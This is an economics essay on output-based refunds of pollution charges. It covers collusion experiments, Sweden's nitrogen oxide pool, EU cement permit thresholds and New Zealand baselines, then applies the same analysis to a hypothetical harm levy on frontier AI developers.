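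Firms in a refund pool deal with each other year after year, so they can sustain a pact against abating without a contract. Under an ordinary refund, a firm that breaks the pact gains 2 in the first year, but if its rival then starts abating too, both lose 2 in every later year. Under an others-only average, the gain and the yearly loss are both 8. Under either rule, keeping the pact pays if a firm values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's, as nearly any company does.

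Raising the charge would not break the pact, because it would increase the gain from cheating and the later losses in the same proportion. The regulator would do better to keep part of the revenue. If it returned only half, the two firms together would lose 2 for each extra unit of emissions, and even a perfect cartel would cut its intensity by 2.

Firms will not necessarily collude, since abating every year is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. Economists have therefore used laboratory experiments to see what people do. The experiments closest to refunded emission charges test yardstick competition between regulated monopolies, so players choose their cost levels rather than their emissions.

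### Two equal firms without communication

Shleifer warned in his original article that firms could defeat yardstick competition by colluding. In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2004) tested whether the choice of yardstick affects this risk. They paired 58 students at Tilburg University, who each ran a regional monopoly for 50 rounds. Players kept the same partner throughout, knew when the game would end and could not discuss their choices.

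In each round, both players chose a unit cost of up to 25 and then a price, which could not exceed a cap. Each player earned the profit on sales plus a bonus that was largest at a cost of 20. The bonus represented the effort a manager saves by not cutting costs, much as a polluter saves money by not abating. For 13 pairs, the cap was the average of the two players' costs, so players influenced their own benchmark as they would under an ordinary refund. For the other 16 pairs, each player's cap was the partner's cost, an others-only average.

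| | Shared average | Others-only average |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions** | | |
| Cost if players act alone | 13.1 | 4 |
| Points per round if both act alone | 353 | 144 |
| Points per round if both choose a cost of 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Points for breaking a pact at 20 | 441 | 544 |
| Welfare if both act alone, as a share of the maximum | 91% | 100% |
| **Results** | | |
| Average number of rounds with both players at 20 | 11.3 | 27.3 |
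| Pairs that never both chose 20 | over 60% | 19% |
| Welfare achieved | 88% | 76% |

A cost of 4 is best for society, and players who acted alone under the others-only average would choose it, but hardly anyone did. Average costs began at about 13 under both rules. From round 15 they were higher under the others-only average, where they reached 18.4 by round 40. Welfare was only slightly above the 73% that full collusion would produce.

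Players understood the game well enough to charge the maximum price about 99% of the time. Collusion also declined in the last few rounds, when players had little future cooperation left to protect, so the collusion was probably deliberate.

The payoffs partly explain why the others-only average did worse. Competition under this rule leaves players with little, so a pact gains each player 256 points a round, compared with 47 under the shared average. Breaking the pact also gains a player more, 144 points instead of 41, but this increase is proportionally smaller. In the emission example, the two increases were equal because output was fixed, whereas in the Tilburg game customers bought less at higher prices.

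Potters and colleagues suggest that players also found it easier to signal under the others-only average. A player who chooses a high cost raises only the partner's cap, so the choice is a clear offer to cooperate. Under the shared average, the same choice also raises the player's own cap and could simply be selfish. Players did respond more strongly to each other under the others-only average, where those with the lower cost in one round raised it by 2.7 on average in the next, compared with 1.3 under the shared average.

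According to Potters and colleagues, the Dutch energy regulator noted in 2001 that leaving a supplier out of its own yardstick removes its individual incentive to manipulate the yardstick, but that suppliers as a group still have an incentive to do so.

### More firms and unequal sizes

Few real industries consist of two equal firms. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) reports experiments at the University of Groningen that compared the same two yardsticks in groups of two and three firms, some equal and some not. Players could chat anonymously before every round. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known ending.

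Each firm in this game sells a fixed amount, so if "cost" is read as emission intensity, the payoffs under the shared average match those of a refunded emission charge of 1 in a pool with fixed outputs. Firms that collude fully all choose a cost of 12. A firm acting alone chooses 12 times its pool share, which is 6 for each of two equal firms and 4 for each of three. Under the others-only average, every firm acting alone chooses 1, the lowest cost allowed.

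The comparison involved 423 students, with 15 to 18 groups for each combination of yardstick and firm sizes. In the table, the price is the average that firms could charge, and full collusion means every firm in the group chose 12.

| Pool shares | Price if firms act alone, shared average | Actual price, shared average | Actual price, others-only average | Full collusion, shared average | Full collusion, others-only average |
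|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 6.00 | 10.32 | 10.73 | 56% | 74% |
| 67%, 33% | 6.67 | 10.76 | 9.80 | 43% | 56% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 4.00 | 11.00 | 10.48 | 72% | 63% |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 4.50 | 10.04 | 8.45 | 58% | 26% |
| 50%, 33%, 17% | 4.67 | 9.48 | 9.06 | 34% | 44% |
| All groups | | 10.32 | 9.71 | 53% | 53% |

Collusion prevented most of the cost reduction expected under both yardsticks. Without collusion, three equal firms would cut their costs from 12 to 4 under the shared average and to 1 under the others-only average. In the experiment, costs averaged 11.00 and 10.48, respectively. In a refund pool, the shared-average result would correspond to firms making only about an eighth of the cuts that the formula *t*(1 − *s*) implies.

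#### Why a third firm did not help

Adding competitors usually makes collusion harder in laboratory markets, but under the shared average, three equal firms colluded more often than two. In *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition*, Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2017) report that more firms may make collusion easier in theory, and that the effect was even stronger in the laboratory. In an earlier version, Dijkstra and colleagues (2014) found that the number of equal firms made no difference in theory, and they described the experimental effect more cautiously.

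A third firm might not help, because the refund formula gives each firm more to gain from a pact when there are three. Two equal firms each face only half the charge, so they abate little even without a pact and save little by making one. Three equal firms each face two-thirds of the charge, so they abate more and would save more by agreeing to stop. In the Groningen game, a pact is worth 1.5 points per unit of output to each of two equal firms and 2.67 to each of three. The gain from breaking the pact rises by the same amount, so the number of firms makes no difference in the simplest theory. But players may care about the size of the gain from a pact as well as its ratio to the gain from breaking it.

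Under the others-only average, firms acting alone face the full charge whatever the size of the group, so adding a third firm does not make a pact more valuable. With this average, three equal firms colluded less often than two, as in ordinary markets. This contrast fits the explanation, although it rests on a small number of groups. The chat probably mattered too, since Dijkstra and colleagues note that experimental cartels of more than two players rarely last without communication.

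#### Why unequal firms colluded less

Differences in firm size seem to matter more than the number of firms, as Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2013) had already concluded in *The effect of industry structure and yardstick design on strategic behavior*. When firms judged against a shared average do not collude, unequal sizes raise prices because a large firm has more influence over its own benchmark. But unequal firms also colluded less, and this effect was stronger, so prices were about 1.5 lower in the unequal groups of three than in the equal ones.

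A small firm has less to gain from a pact. Suppose one firm produces two-thirds of the output and the other one-third. If each acts alone under the shared average, the large firm chooses a cost of 8 and the small one 4. The large firm then in effect pays the small one exactly what the small one gives up by cutting its costs. So the small firm earns 6 points per unit of output whether they compete or collude, while the large firm earns 4 if they compete and 6 if they collude.

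The same arithmetic applies to a refunded emission charge with the abatement costs used in the examples. In a pool of two, a firm with less than a third of the output would lose by joining a pact in which neither firm abates. The large firm could still offer to compensate it, because the pact saves the two firms money overall. Unequal shares therefore help a regulator by making such a pact harder to reach, although they raise abatement costs when firms act alone.

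In theory, collusion between firms with shares of two-thirds and one-third should never last under the shared average, but the players colluded fully in 43% of rounds. One reason may be that Dijkstra and colleagues adjusted the payments so that players in small and large firms earned the same amount from full collusion. This removed disputes about fairness that real firms would have to settle.

Firms of unequal size also colluded less than equal-sized firms under the others-only average, although colluding under that rule is worth the same per unit of output to firms of every size. The theory doesn't explain this, so differences in size may make agreement harder in ways that the payoffs don't capture.

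#### Whether the others-only average is better

The Tilburg and Groningen results conflict less than they appear to. Potters and colleagues found that the others-only average led to more collusion and lower welfare, while Dijkstra and colleagues found that it led to lower prices and recommend it. But for two equal firms, the only case in both experiments, prices and collusion in Groningen were also higher under the others-only average, though not significantly. Its advantage in Groningen came mainly from groups of three and firms of unequal size.

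In the Groningen experiment, firms colluded equally often whether they were judged against the shared average or the average of the other firms. Leaving a firm out of its own benchmark lowered prices only in rounds without full collusion, where the average price was 7.29, compared with 8.61 under the shared average. The overall price difference was about 0.6 and significant only at the 10% level, which is weak support for leaving firms out of their own benchmark, a rule whose budget may not balance.

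#### Using the cleanest firm as the benchmark

A regulator could judge every firm against the best one instead of an average. Dijkstra and colleagues tested this in a separate comparison of four yardsticks. The 132 students played in pairs, with shares of two-thirds and one-third. When the lower of the two costs set the price for both firms, players colluded fully in 92% of rounds, and the average price was 11.65, the highest under any of the four yardsticks.

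Under this rule, a firm that cuts its cost below its rival's also lowers its own price by the same amount, so it gains nothing from moving first. An emission charge that used the cleanest firm's emission intensity as the benchmark would have the same flaw. The cleanest firm would pay nothing however dirty it was, and if all firms stayed equally dirty, none would have a reason to start abating.

### Rewards for contributing more than others

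Even without collusion, an incentive based on other people's behavior could fail because players don't understand it or don't respond to it. Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000) tested such an incentive in *A simple mechanism for the efficient provision of public goods*. Each player in a group divided money between a private account and a project that benefited everyone. Players in these games usually contribute too little because they benefit from the project whether or not they contribute. Under the mechanism, which Falkinger had proposed in 1996, players who contribute more than the average of the others receive a subsidy on the difference, and those who contribute less pay a tax on it.

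Falkinger and colleagues tested a mechanism that taxes players who contribute less than the average of the others in their group and subsidizes those who contribute more. It corresponds to judging firms of equal size against the average of the other firms, with contributions in place of abatement. The taxes always pay for the subsidies. In one version, each player in a group of four had 50 points. In theory, each would contribute 10 points without the mechanism and 30 with a tax and subsidy rate of two-thirds. Falkinger and colleagues report that the mechanism immediately produced large gains in many different settings, and that the theory predicted behavior rather well.

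Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) repeated the test with 27 pairs of players in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment*. The pairs played 20 rounds without the mechanism and then 20 with it, and players never learned who their partners were. The best total contribution for a pair was 40 points.

| Total contribution per pair | Rate of 1/3 | Rate of 9/19 |
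|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the mechanism | 20 | 20 |
| Actual, last five rounds without it | 25.1 | 23.0 |
| Predicted with the mechanism | 30 | 38 |
| Actual, first five rounds with it | 38.4 | 52.2 |
| Actual, last five rounds with it | 29.0 | 39.0 |

Players took some time to adjust but ended up within about one point of the prediction at both rates. Another 15 pairs used a different scheme, in which players offered to subsidize each other's contributions. In theory this should have brought the total to 40, but it was only 31.7 in the last five rounds. Players found the scheme harder to understand, which Bracht and colleagues consider one possible reason for the shortfall.

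So people in groups as small as two can respond to a benchmark based on others almost exactly as theory predicts. The mechanism was easier to make work here than an emission charge would be, because contributing more also made the group better off. In the yardstick games, the group gained by doing the opposite of what the regulator wanted, so the high costs there suggest collusion more than confusion.

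### From students to firms

None of these experiments involved pollution. The payoffs in the Groningen experiment match those of a refunded charge, but the players read about production costs, and their choices harmed only imaginary customers. People might hesitate more over a pact that made their neighbors ill. The players were also mostly students playing for small sums. They earned an average of about $23 in Tilburg, €16 in Groningen and £10 in the experiment by Bracht and colleagues, for sessions of roughly two hours.

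The Groningen players could chat freely and faced no penalty for colluding, whereas companies would risk fines for agreeing not to abate. This probably made collusion more common than it would be among firms that fear prosecution. The Tilburg players, however, colluded without communicating, and firms that did the same would leave no messages for a competition authority to find.

Players could also change their costs every round for free, and they soon learned what the others had done. When two firms share a refund, a firm that knows both outputs can work out its rival's emissions from the refund, but it can't retaliate quickly if abatement means installing a catalyst. A firm that breaks a pact could therefore profit for longer than one round. But firms can keep a pact to stay dirty just by not investing.

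The players in the yardstick experiments ran separate monopolies and did not compete for customers. Firms that share both a refund pool and a market may want to raise each other's costs, which gives them another reason to break a pact. But they may also be used to coordinating their prices, which could make a pact easier to keep. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. They also did not include a benchmark fixed in advance, so they did not test the prediction that a fixed rebate would remove the temptation to collude.

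## What working schemes show about large participants and gaming

Sweden, the European Union and New Zealand have all given companies refunds or free permits in proportion to their output. Sweden refunds the revenue from its nitrogen oxide charge to so many firms that none has much influence on the refund. The EU gave cement plants free carbon permits in amounts that jumped at certain levels of output, and companies adjusted their production to reach those levels. New Zealand gives out free permits for each unit of output, and in some industries only one firm receives them.

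### Sweden's refund pool

Sweden charges the operators of boilers, gas turbines and stationary engines that deliver at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year. According to the Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13* (2025), 205 companies with 289 plants were liable in 2023. If these companies were all the same size, each would receive about 0.5% of the refund pool, so it would face 99.5% of the charge on each extra unit of emissions.

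Owners' shares are far from equal. But if no share is above 12%, the largest recorded for any owner, the concentration index cannot be above 0.12, so the average effective charge must be at least 88% of the nominal charge.

Inflation may have weakened the charge just as much. Parliament decided on 40 kronor per kilogram in 1990 and did not raise the rate to 50 until 2008. In 1990 prices, the average charge between 1992 and 1996 was worth 36.3 kronor, 9% less than the official rate.

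#### What the charge achieved

The pool's emission intensity had halved by 2007, but the charge was not the only possible cause. Sweden had also set emission limits for individual plants since 1988, as Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner note. The best evidence that the charge mattered comes from the smaller plants that joined in 1996 and 1997. Sterner and Höglund report that when these plants joined, they emitted about as much per unit of energy as the original plants had in 1992, and that their emissions immediately began to fall.

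Naturvårdsverket estimated in 1997 that investments in equipment had cut emissions by 14,570 tons and fine-tuning by another 4,000, compared with a cut of 5,960 tons a year if Sweden had used only emission limits. Sterner and Höglund think even 5,960 may overstate the limits' effect, since most plants were operating well below them. They also cite an American comparison of coal plants with similar equipment, in which the only Swedish plant had about half the emission rate of the foreign ones.

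Höglund-Isaksson estimated abatement costs from a survey of 114 plants and calculated what each sector would have emitted in 1996 if plants had, as theory predicts, abated until the last kilogram cost as much as the charge. Energy plants emitted 289 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, slightly less than the predicted 300. Pulp and paper plants emitted 336 instead of 250, and chemical and food plants emitted 235 instead of 100.

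Pool shares probably don't explain these gaps. Power and heating plants produced over half of the pool's energy in 2024, so energy companies are the most likely to have large shares, yet the energy sector was the only one that did as much as predicted. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that paper and food companies had more pressing concerns than their boilers, while energy was the energy companies' main product and many of them were publicly owned.

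The refund's subsidy to output seems to have done little harm. Sterner and Höglund calculated that a plain tax would have cut output by only 2–3%. In the scheme's first five years, removing each kilogram of nitrogen oxides cost society an estimated 25 to 40 kronor, of which the excess output caused by the refund accounted for about one krona. Monitoring accounted for about 20% of the total cost, and increases in other pollutants for 23%.

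Sweden's experience therefore shows that a refunded charge can work well when many firms share the refund, but it provides very little evidence about how one would work in a pool of two or five firms.

Average emission intensity has also stopped falling. Naturvårdsverket reports 0.171 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 2015 and 0.176 in 2024. A fixed charge would have this effect in a pool of any size once firms had taken every measure that cost less than the charge.

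#### How firms still affect one another

Even in this large pool, a firm's refund depends on what other firms do. In 2018, Naturvårdsverket rejected several companies' emission measurements and replaced them with higher calculated figures. The refund rose from 8.41 to 8.86 kronor per megawatt-hour and returned to 8.41 the next year. A company producing 1,000 gigawatt-hours would have received about 450,000 kronor more in 2018, largely because others had not measured their emissions properly.

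This dependence gives firms a reason to keep their methods of cutting emissions secret. Suppose a plant that produces 100 gigawatt-hours a year finds a better way to tune its burners. If it shares the method and every other plant cuts its emissions by 10%, the refund falls by about 0.88 kronor per megawatt-hour, costing the plant about 88,000 kronor a year that it would not lose under a plain tax.

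A small pool share does not solve this problem, because an idea that spreads through the whole pool lowers the average sharply, and every firm loses the same proportion of its refund. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that this may have mattered in Sweden, where about a third of the early reductions came from free or nearly free adjustments that firms could not have patented. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how much knowledge firms withheld.

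Outside equipment suppliers have no such reason to hold back. They can sell to every plant in the pool, and each small plant values the equipment almost as highly as it would under a plain tax. But if the plants bargained with a supplier as one group, the refund would remove their reason to buy, as it would for a single firm that owned the whole pool.

#### Thresholds and measurement

A plant can leave the Swedish scheme by producing just under the minimum. At the wood industry's average emission intensity in 2024, a plant producing 25 gigawatt-hours would pay a net 186,000 kronor, plus the cost of its measuring instruments, so it might well prefer to produce slightly less.

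Sterner and Höglund found some signs that plants had limited production to stay out of Sweden's scheme. When Sweden lowered the minimum output from 50 to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1996, fifteen plants entered with outputs between 50 and 55. Production at that level would have made them liable under the old rule, so some of them had probably been holding it just below 50. The effect was small, since the fifteen plants accounted for only 1.7% of the pool's output and 2.2% of its emissions.

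Firms could also gain by reporting their emissions or energy incorrectly. Under Section 5 of the Act, a plant without approved measurements pays as if it emitted 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel (0.9 kilograms per megawatt-hour), several times the pool's average, which discourages firms from neglecting their instruments. If the instruments fail for up to 1,440 hours in a year, the plant can instead report one and a half times its emissions under similar conditions.

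The Swedish EPA's guidance for operators, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, describes the other checks. Companies declare their emissions and energy by 25 January. An accredited laboratory compares each plant's instruments with its own at least once a year, and the agency audits some plants on site. The agency can correct a charge or refund up to six years later. In 2024, it found that 19 plants had not met all the requirements, mostly because of shortcomings in their monthly checks.

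A plant can earn a larger refund without gaming the scheme. For example, it can install a condenser that recovers heat from its exhaust gases. This raises its useful energy, and so its refund, without burning more fuel.

#### Lower refunds and a smaller pool

Naturvårdsverket proposed returning only 60% of the revenue, partly on the grounds that the refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions. Judged by the effective charge, this argument has little support. Returning 60% would raise the charge from 44 kronor to 46.40 for a company with 12% of the pool, and from 49.75 to 49.85 for one with 0.5%.

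A lower refund could still reduce emissions by shrinking the subsidy to output. Larger net bills might also attract managers' attention, which would fit Mohlin's finding about plants with high net payments. But the agency's argument is a forecast, and the official 2024 results still show a full refund after costs.

The same proposal would have created a much smaller pool for recovery boilers, in which pulp mills burn the liquid left over from cooking wood. The charge has always exempted these boilers. Naturvårdsverket proposed including about 30 of them, which together emit almost 9,000 tonnes a year, and giving them a separate pool for the first five years. Their owners would then not have had to compete immediately with cleaner power stations.

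Pool shares would have mattered more in the separate pool. Suppose one company owned six of 30 equal boilers and so had 20% of that pool. It would face 40 of the 50 kronor with a full refund and 44 with the proposed 60% refund. The lower refund therefore makes more sense for the small pool than for the large one. The government announced in its autumn 2024 budget bill that it would extend the charge to recovery boilers.

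### Free permits for European cement

Cement producers in the EU's carbon market receive many of their permits free, to limit carbon leakage. Between 2013 and 2020, a plant's free permits depended on its past clinker output and on a benchmark of 0.766 permits per tonne, which a correction factor reduced to 0.722 in 2013.

The EU made the number of permits also depend on the previous year's output, to avoid giving full allocations to nearly idle plants. A plant received its full allocation if it produced at least 50% of its historical level, half if it produced between 25% and 50%, a quarter if it produced between 10% and 25%, and nothing if it produced less than 10%.

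*EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) shows why a company might produce more clinker than nearby buyers want. Suppose a plant used to make 1 million tonnes a year but now has buyers for only 400,000. If it makes another 100,000 tonnes, it reaches the 50% threshold and doubles its free permits. At a carbon price of €9, the extra permits are worth €3.25 million. The plant needs permits worth €0.72 million for the additional emissions, so it gains €2.53 million.

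This is about €25 for each extra tonne of clinker. The company could sell the clinker for up to €25 a tonne less than it cost to make and still make a profit.

Allocating permits in strict proportion to output would not have had this effect. Each extra tonne of output would have earned the plant 0.722 permits, worth €6.50, while its 0.8 tonnes of emissions would have cost €7.20. The permits would have offset most of that cost, but they would not have made it worth producing the extra tonne at a loss.

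#### Estimating the excess

The thresholds first mattered in 2012, when plants' output determined their free permits for 2013. Branger and colleagues studied 246 clinker plants across the EU and estimated what each would have produced in 2012 without the thresholds. A simple comparison with 2011 would not have isolated the thresholds' effect, because cement consumption fell by 13% between the two years.

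Because plants do not publish their clinker output, the economists inferred it from carbon dioxide emissions, which closely track it. They used the 2013 allocations to check which plants had reached a threshold. They then used earlier years to estimate how production responded to regional cement consumption. On average, when consumption fell by 1 million tonnes, clinker production fell by 0.65 million and net exports of clinker rose by 0.16 million. They adjusted the predicted production for each plant's history.

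The final version of *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds* (2015) puts the excess clinker output in 2012 at 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of the EU total. The 2014 draft had estimated 5.8 million, almost all of it in countries where demand had collapsed. By the draft's figures, output was 21% higher in Spain and 42% higher in Greece than it would otherwise have been. In the countries with low demand, the thresholds should have reduced the allocations of 42 plants, but only 20 lost permits.

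These estimates depend on a prediction of what plants would otherwise have produced, but other evidence supports them. In 2012, many plants in the low-demand countries operated close to the 25% and 50% thresholds, while the predicted outputs show no such pattern. Cement executives also confirmed in interviews that they had adjusted production in this way.

#### Companies with several plants

A company with several plants could reach the thresholds without finding many new customers, by moving production from a busy plant to a quiet one. One company in Portugal ran its three plants at 34%, 55% and 71% of their historical emissions in 2011. In 2012 it ran them at 64%, 51% and 60%, so that all three qualified for full allocations. A Greek company closed one plant and raised another from 34% to 49%, which was also enough. (A plant at 50% of its historical output typically showed up at about 45%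 of its historical emissions, because companies kept their most efficient kilns running.)

Under the thresholds, a large company gained from having more ways to rearrange its production, even if it had no influence on the benchmark. This effect of size is unrelated to the formula *t*(1 − *s*). A rule based on each company's total output would have removed the gain from moving clinker between plants, but companies would still have had a reason to raise their total.

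In the countries with low demand, the draft attributes 1.6 million tonnes of the remaining excess to clinker exports and 1.7 million to cement exports. Much of the exported clinker went to Africa and Latin America. Here the free permits led European plants to take over production from other countries, although they were meant to stop European production from moving abroad.

Companies used the remaining 2.4 million tonnes of clinker in domestic cement. Replacing some clinker with cheaper materials such as slag is one of the best ways to reduce the industry's emissions, but in Spain the proportion of clinker in cement rose from 76% to 82% in a year.

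The unit of output made this easier. An allocation based on clinker weakens the incentive to use less of it, while one based on cement encourages companies to buy clinker from producers outside the scheme. California's carbon market bases allocations on both the clinker a plant makes and the minerals it adds, so it rewards plants for adding minerals but not for buying clinker.

#### What the thresholds saved

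The draft also calculates how many free permits the plants would have received under different rules.

| Rule | Free permits (millions) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 | |
| Thresholds, if companies had not adjusted output | 127.4 | 12% |
| Thresholds, with companies' actual output | 138.1 | 4% |
| Allocation in proportion to output | 98.6 | 32% |

Companies' adjustments thus cancelled more than 60% of the intended reduction. The final article reports the same 4% and 32%. Branger and colleagues conclude that allocation in proportion to output would work better than thresholds for cement. They doubt that adding more thresholds would help, because more plants would then be just below a threshold.

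The 32% measures only the number of permits. To calculate it, Branger and colleagues assume that plants would have produced the same amount under a proportional allocation as under a fixed one, although theory predicts that a payment per tonne would raise output. They defend the assumption with interviews in which producers said they had not added the value of their free permits to their prices, partly for fear of losing the permits or attracting new competitors. If that is right, output was already about as high as a proportional allocation would have made it. But the study does not measure the effect of a proportional subsidy, and its 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker should not count as evidence against one.

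It can't test whether firms in a small pool have less incentive to abate either, because the benchmark was fixed in advance, as in the American cement simulation.

### Single-firm industries in New Zealand

In some industries in New Zealand's carbon market, one firm's emissions can determine the baseline used to allocate free permits. The government gives these permits to industries with high emissions and foreign competitors. A firm's allocation is its output multiplied by the baseline for its activity and by a rate of assistance, which began at 90% for the most emission-intensive activities. The baseline is the average emission intensity of the firms that carried out the activity in certain past years. New Zealand has only one aluminum smelter, so the baseline for aluminum smelting comes from that smelter's own emissions.

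As long as the baseline stays fixed, the smelter faces the full carbon price. But the government used baseline data from the late 2000s for more than a decade, so a firm that became cleaner in that time kept receiving permits for emissions it no longer caused, a problem known as over-allocation. A 2023 law provided for new baselines that use more recent data.

Updating a baseline reduces over-allocation, but in a single-firm industry it also removes most of the firm's savings from cutting emissions. Suppose the government updated the baseline every ten years to match the firm's current intensity and kept the rate of assistance at 90%. If the firm cut its emissions just after an update, it would keep the full saving for ten years and a tenth of it from then on. At a 5% discount rate, its effective charge would be 45% of the carbon price. If it made the same cut a year before the next update,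 its effective charge would be 14%, so it would do better to wait until after the update.

As with the infrequent resets described earlier, the firm might gain by polluting more in the years that determine the baseline. If it knew which three years would count and emitted an extra tonne per unit of output in each, it would need three more permits per unit of annual output but receive nine more over the next decade. The government can prevent this by basing the update on years that have already passed when it is announced, but firms may still expect a later update and abate less.

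These figures follow from the allocation rule and don't measure how the smelter behaved. They suggest that a single-firm industry needs an outside benchmark, such as one based on similar plants abroad, if the government wants to update the benchmark often without weakening the incentive to abate.

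## Frontier AI developers as a small refund pool

Sweden's refund pool has 205 companies, while New Zealand's only aluminum smelter has a baseline to itself. A pool of the companies that train the most capable AI models would be much closer to the smelter's case. Suppose a regulator could measure each developer's expected harm to others and charge for it at a rate *t*. Expected harm takes the place of emissions, and *m* is expected harm per unit of output. If the regulator refunded the revenue in proportion to output, each developer would face an effective charge of *t*(1 − *s*).

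### Proposals that come close

Nobody appears to have proposed refunding an AI levy in proportion to output, although several published proposals contain parts of the idea. The calculations below therefore apply Fischer's formula to a new case.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that a government could lower the tax on developers whose systems do well on standardized safety tests. Each developer's tax would depend on its own results and a public standard, so its share of a refund pool would not matter. But a developer whose system had passed would get no further tax cut for making it safer, and Faivre and Cen warn that firms might pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much. They also consider taxing the excess profits of companies with large models. That would raise money from the biggest developers, but a company that halved its expected harm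 would owe as much as before.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) combines tax credits for safety research, credits for customers who buy safe AI, and escalating penalties for companies that break the rules. The revenue from penalties would go to public safety research. Because none of it would be refunded to developers, even the largest would bear the full penalty. The credits are easier to abuse. A summary on Arbel's website mentions "safety-washing", in which companies pass off other work as safety work. Firms could similarly exaggerate their costs under Norway's fund.

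*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes the closest design, a trading system for saving energy. Each company would receive free allowances equal to the computation it performs for users multiplied by a benchmark for power use. Efficient companies could sell their spare allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform less computation under this system, but their proof assumes each company's allowances are fixed. Under their allocation rule, however, allowances grow with computation. If the benchmark is 10 units of power per unit of computation and a company needs only 8, each extra unit of computation gives it 2 allowances to sell. The company therefore has a reason to compute more, just as a clean firm in a refund pool has a reason to expand. Bornstein and Bedi also expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. If regulators updated it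 using the companies' own results, large companies would gain influence over it.

Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention another idea that avoids this problem. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. The refund would depend only on the developer's own record, but the most it could lose would be the deposit and the interest.

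### Shares by revenue and computing power

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualized revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to anonymous *Wall Street Journal* sources cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). If these two companies formed the pool, Anthropic would have 62% of its revenue and OpenAI 38%.

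Google's AI revenue is harder to estimate because it does not sell its Gemini models as a separate business. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue as $30.71 billion, or about $123 billion a year, but that figure includes ordinary computing services. The table therefore shows one pool that counts all of this revenue and another that counts a quarter of it.

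Commitments to buy computing power are a second measure for Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts them at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. They cover many years, so they reflect the companies' plans better than their current output.

| Effective charge, as a share of *t* | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Pool average (1 − *H*) |
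|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, two developers | 38% | 62% | | 47% |
| Computing commitments, two developers | 46% | 54% | | 50% |
| Annualized revenue, with all of Google Cloud | 68% | 80% | 52% | 63% |
| Annualized revenue, with a quarter of Google Cloud | 50% | 69% | 81% | 62% |

The average effective charge is at least 88% of the official charge in Sweden's pool, but only 47% to 63% in a pool of frontier AI developers. To make the average developer face the full cost of its expected harm, a regulator would have to set the official charge at 1.6 to 2.1 times that cost.

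The share of Google Cloud revenue counted as AI hardly affects the average charge, but it does affect each company's charge. Counting only a quarter of that revenue raises Google's effective charge from 52% to 81% and lowers Anthropic's from 68% to 50%. Each company would therefore have reason to dispute this accounting rule.

Adding more developers would raise the effective charge, though not by much if the new ones were small. With four developers and invented shares of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, the effective charges would be 60%, 65%, 85% and 90% of *t*, and the average weighted by share would be 68.5% of *t*.

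These revenue figures are too imprecise to use for paying refunds. Parekh put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $70 billion eight days before Forlini's article. With that figure, Anthropic's effective charge in the pool of two would be 46% instead of 38%. Forlini explains that annualized revenue is an informal measure that scales up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day to a full year. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds a projection of how much customers will use its products. A refund based on annualized revenue would reward optimistic forecasts, so a regulator would need audited sales for a completed year.

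But these shares can change a lot within a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies had combined annualized revenue of $30 billion at the start of 2026, including $9 billion for Anthropic. By August the total was $105 billion, including about $65 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's share of a two-company pool would have risen from 30% to 62% in eight months.

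If the regulator had tried to offset the companies' influence by charging each one *t*/(1 − *s*), using January shares, then by August Anthropic would have faced an effective charge of 54% of *t* and OpenAI 206%.

### What counts as output

AI developers have no common unit of output as neutral as the useful energy from Swedish boilers. Each of the several candidates would reward something the regulator doesn't want.

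#### Tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge business customers by the token. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that outside software sends nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, or about 17 quadrillion a year.

A developer could increase its refund by having a small, harmless model write text that nobody reads. Suppose the levy raises $20 billion a year and the four developers in the pool process 40 quadrillion tokens, so the refund is 50 cents per million tokens. Suppose also that a million junk tokens cost 10 cents to generate. The smallest developer, with 10% of the pool, could double its 4 quadrillion tokens for $400 million. It would pay no extra levy, because the junk would do no harm. Its share would rise to 18% and its refund would rise by $1.64 billion at its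 rivals' expense, for a profit of $1.24 billion.

The largest developer would make only $690 million by generating the same 4 quadrillion tokens, because it would dilute the refund on its own large output. Concentration therefore weakens, but doesn't remove, both the incentive to game the output measure and the incentive to reduce harm. If four equal developers all generated junk for as long as it was profitable, the pool's output would reach 150 quadrillion tokens, and they would spend $11 billion a year on text nobody reads.

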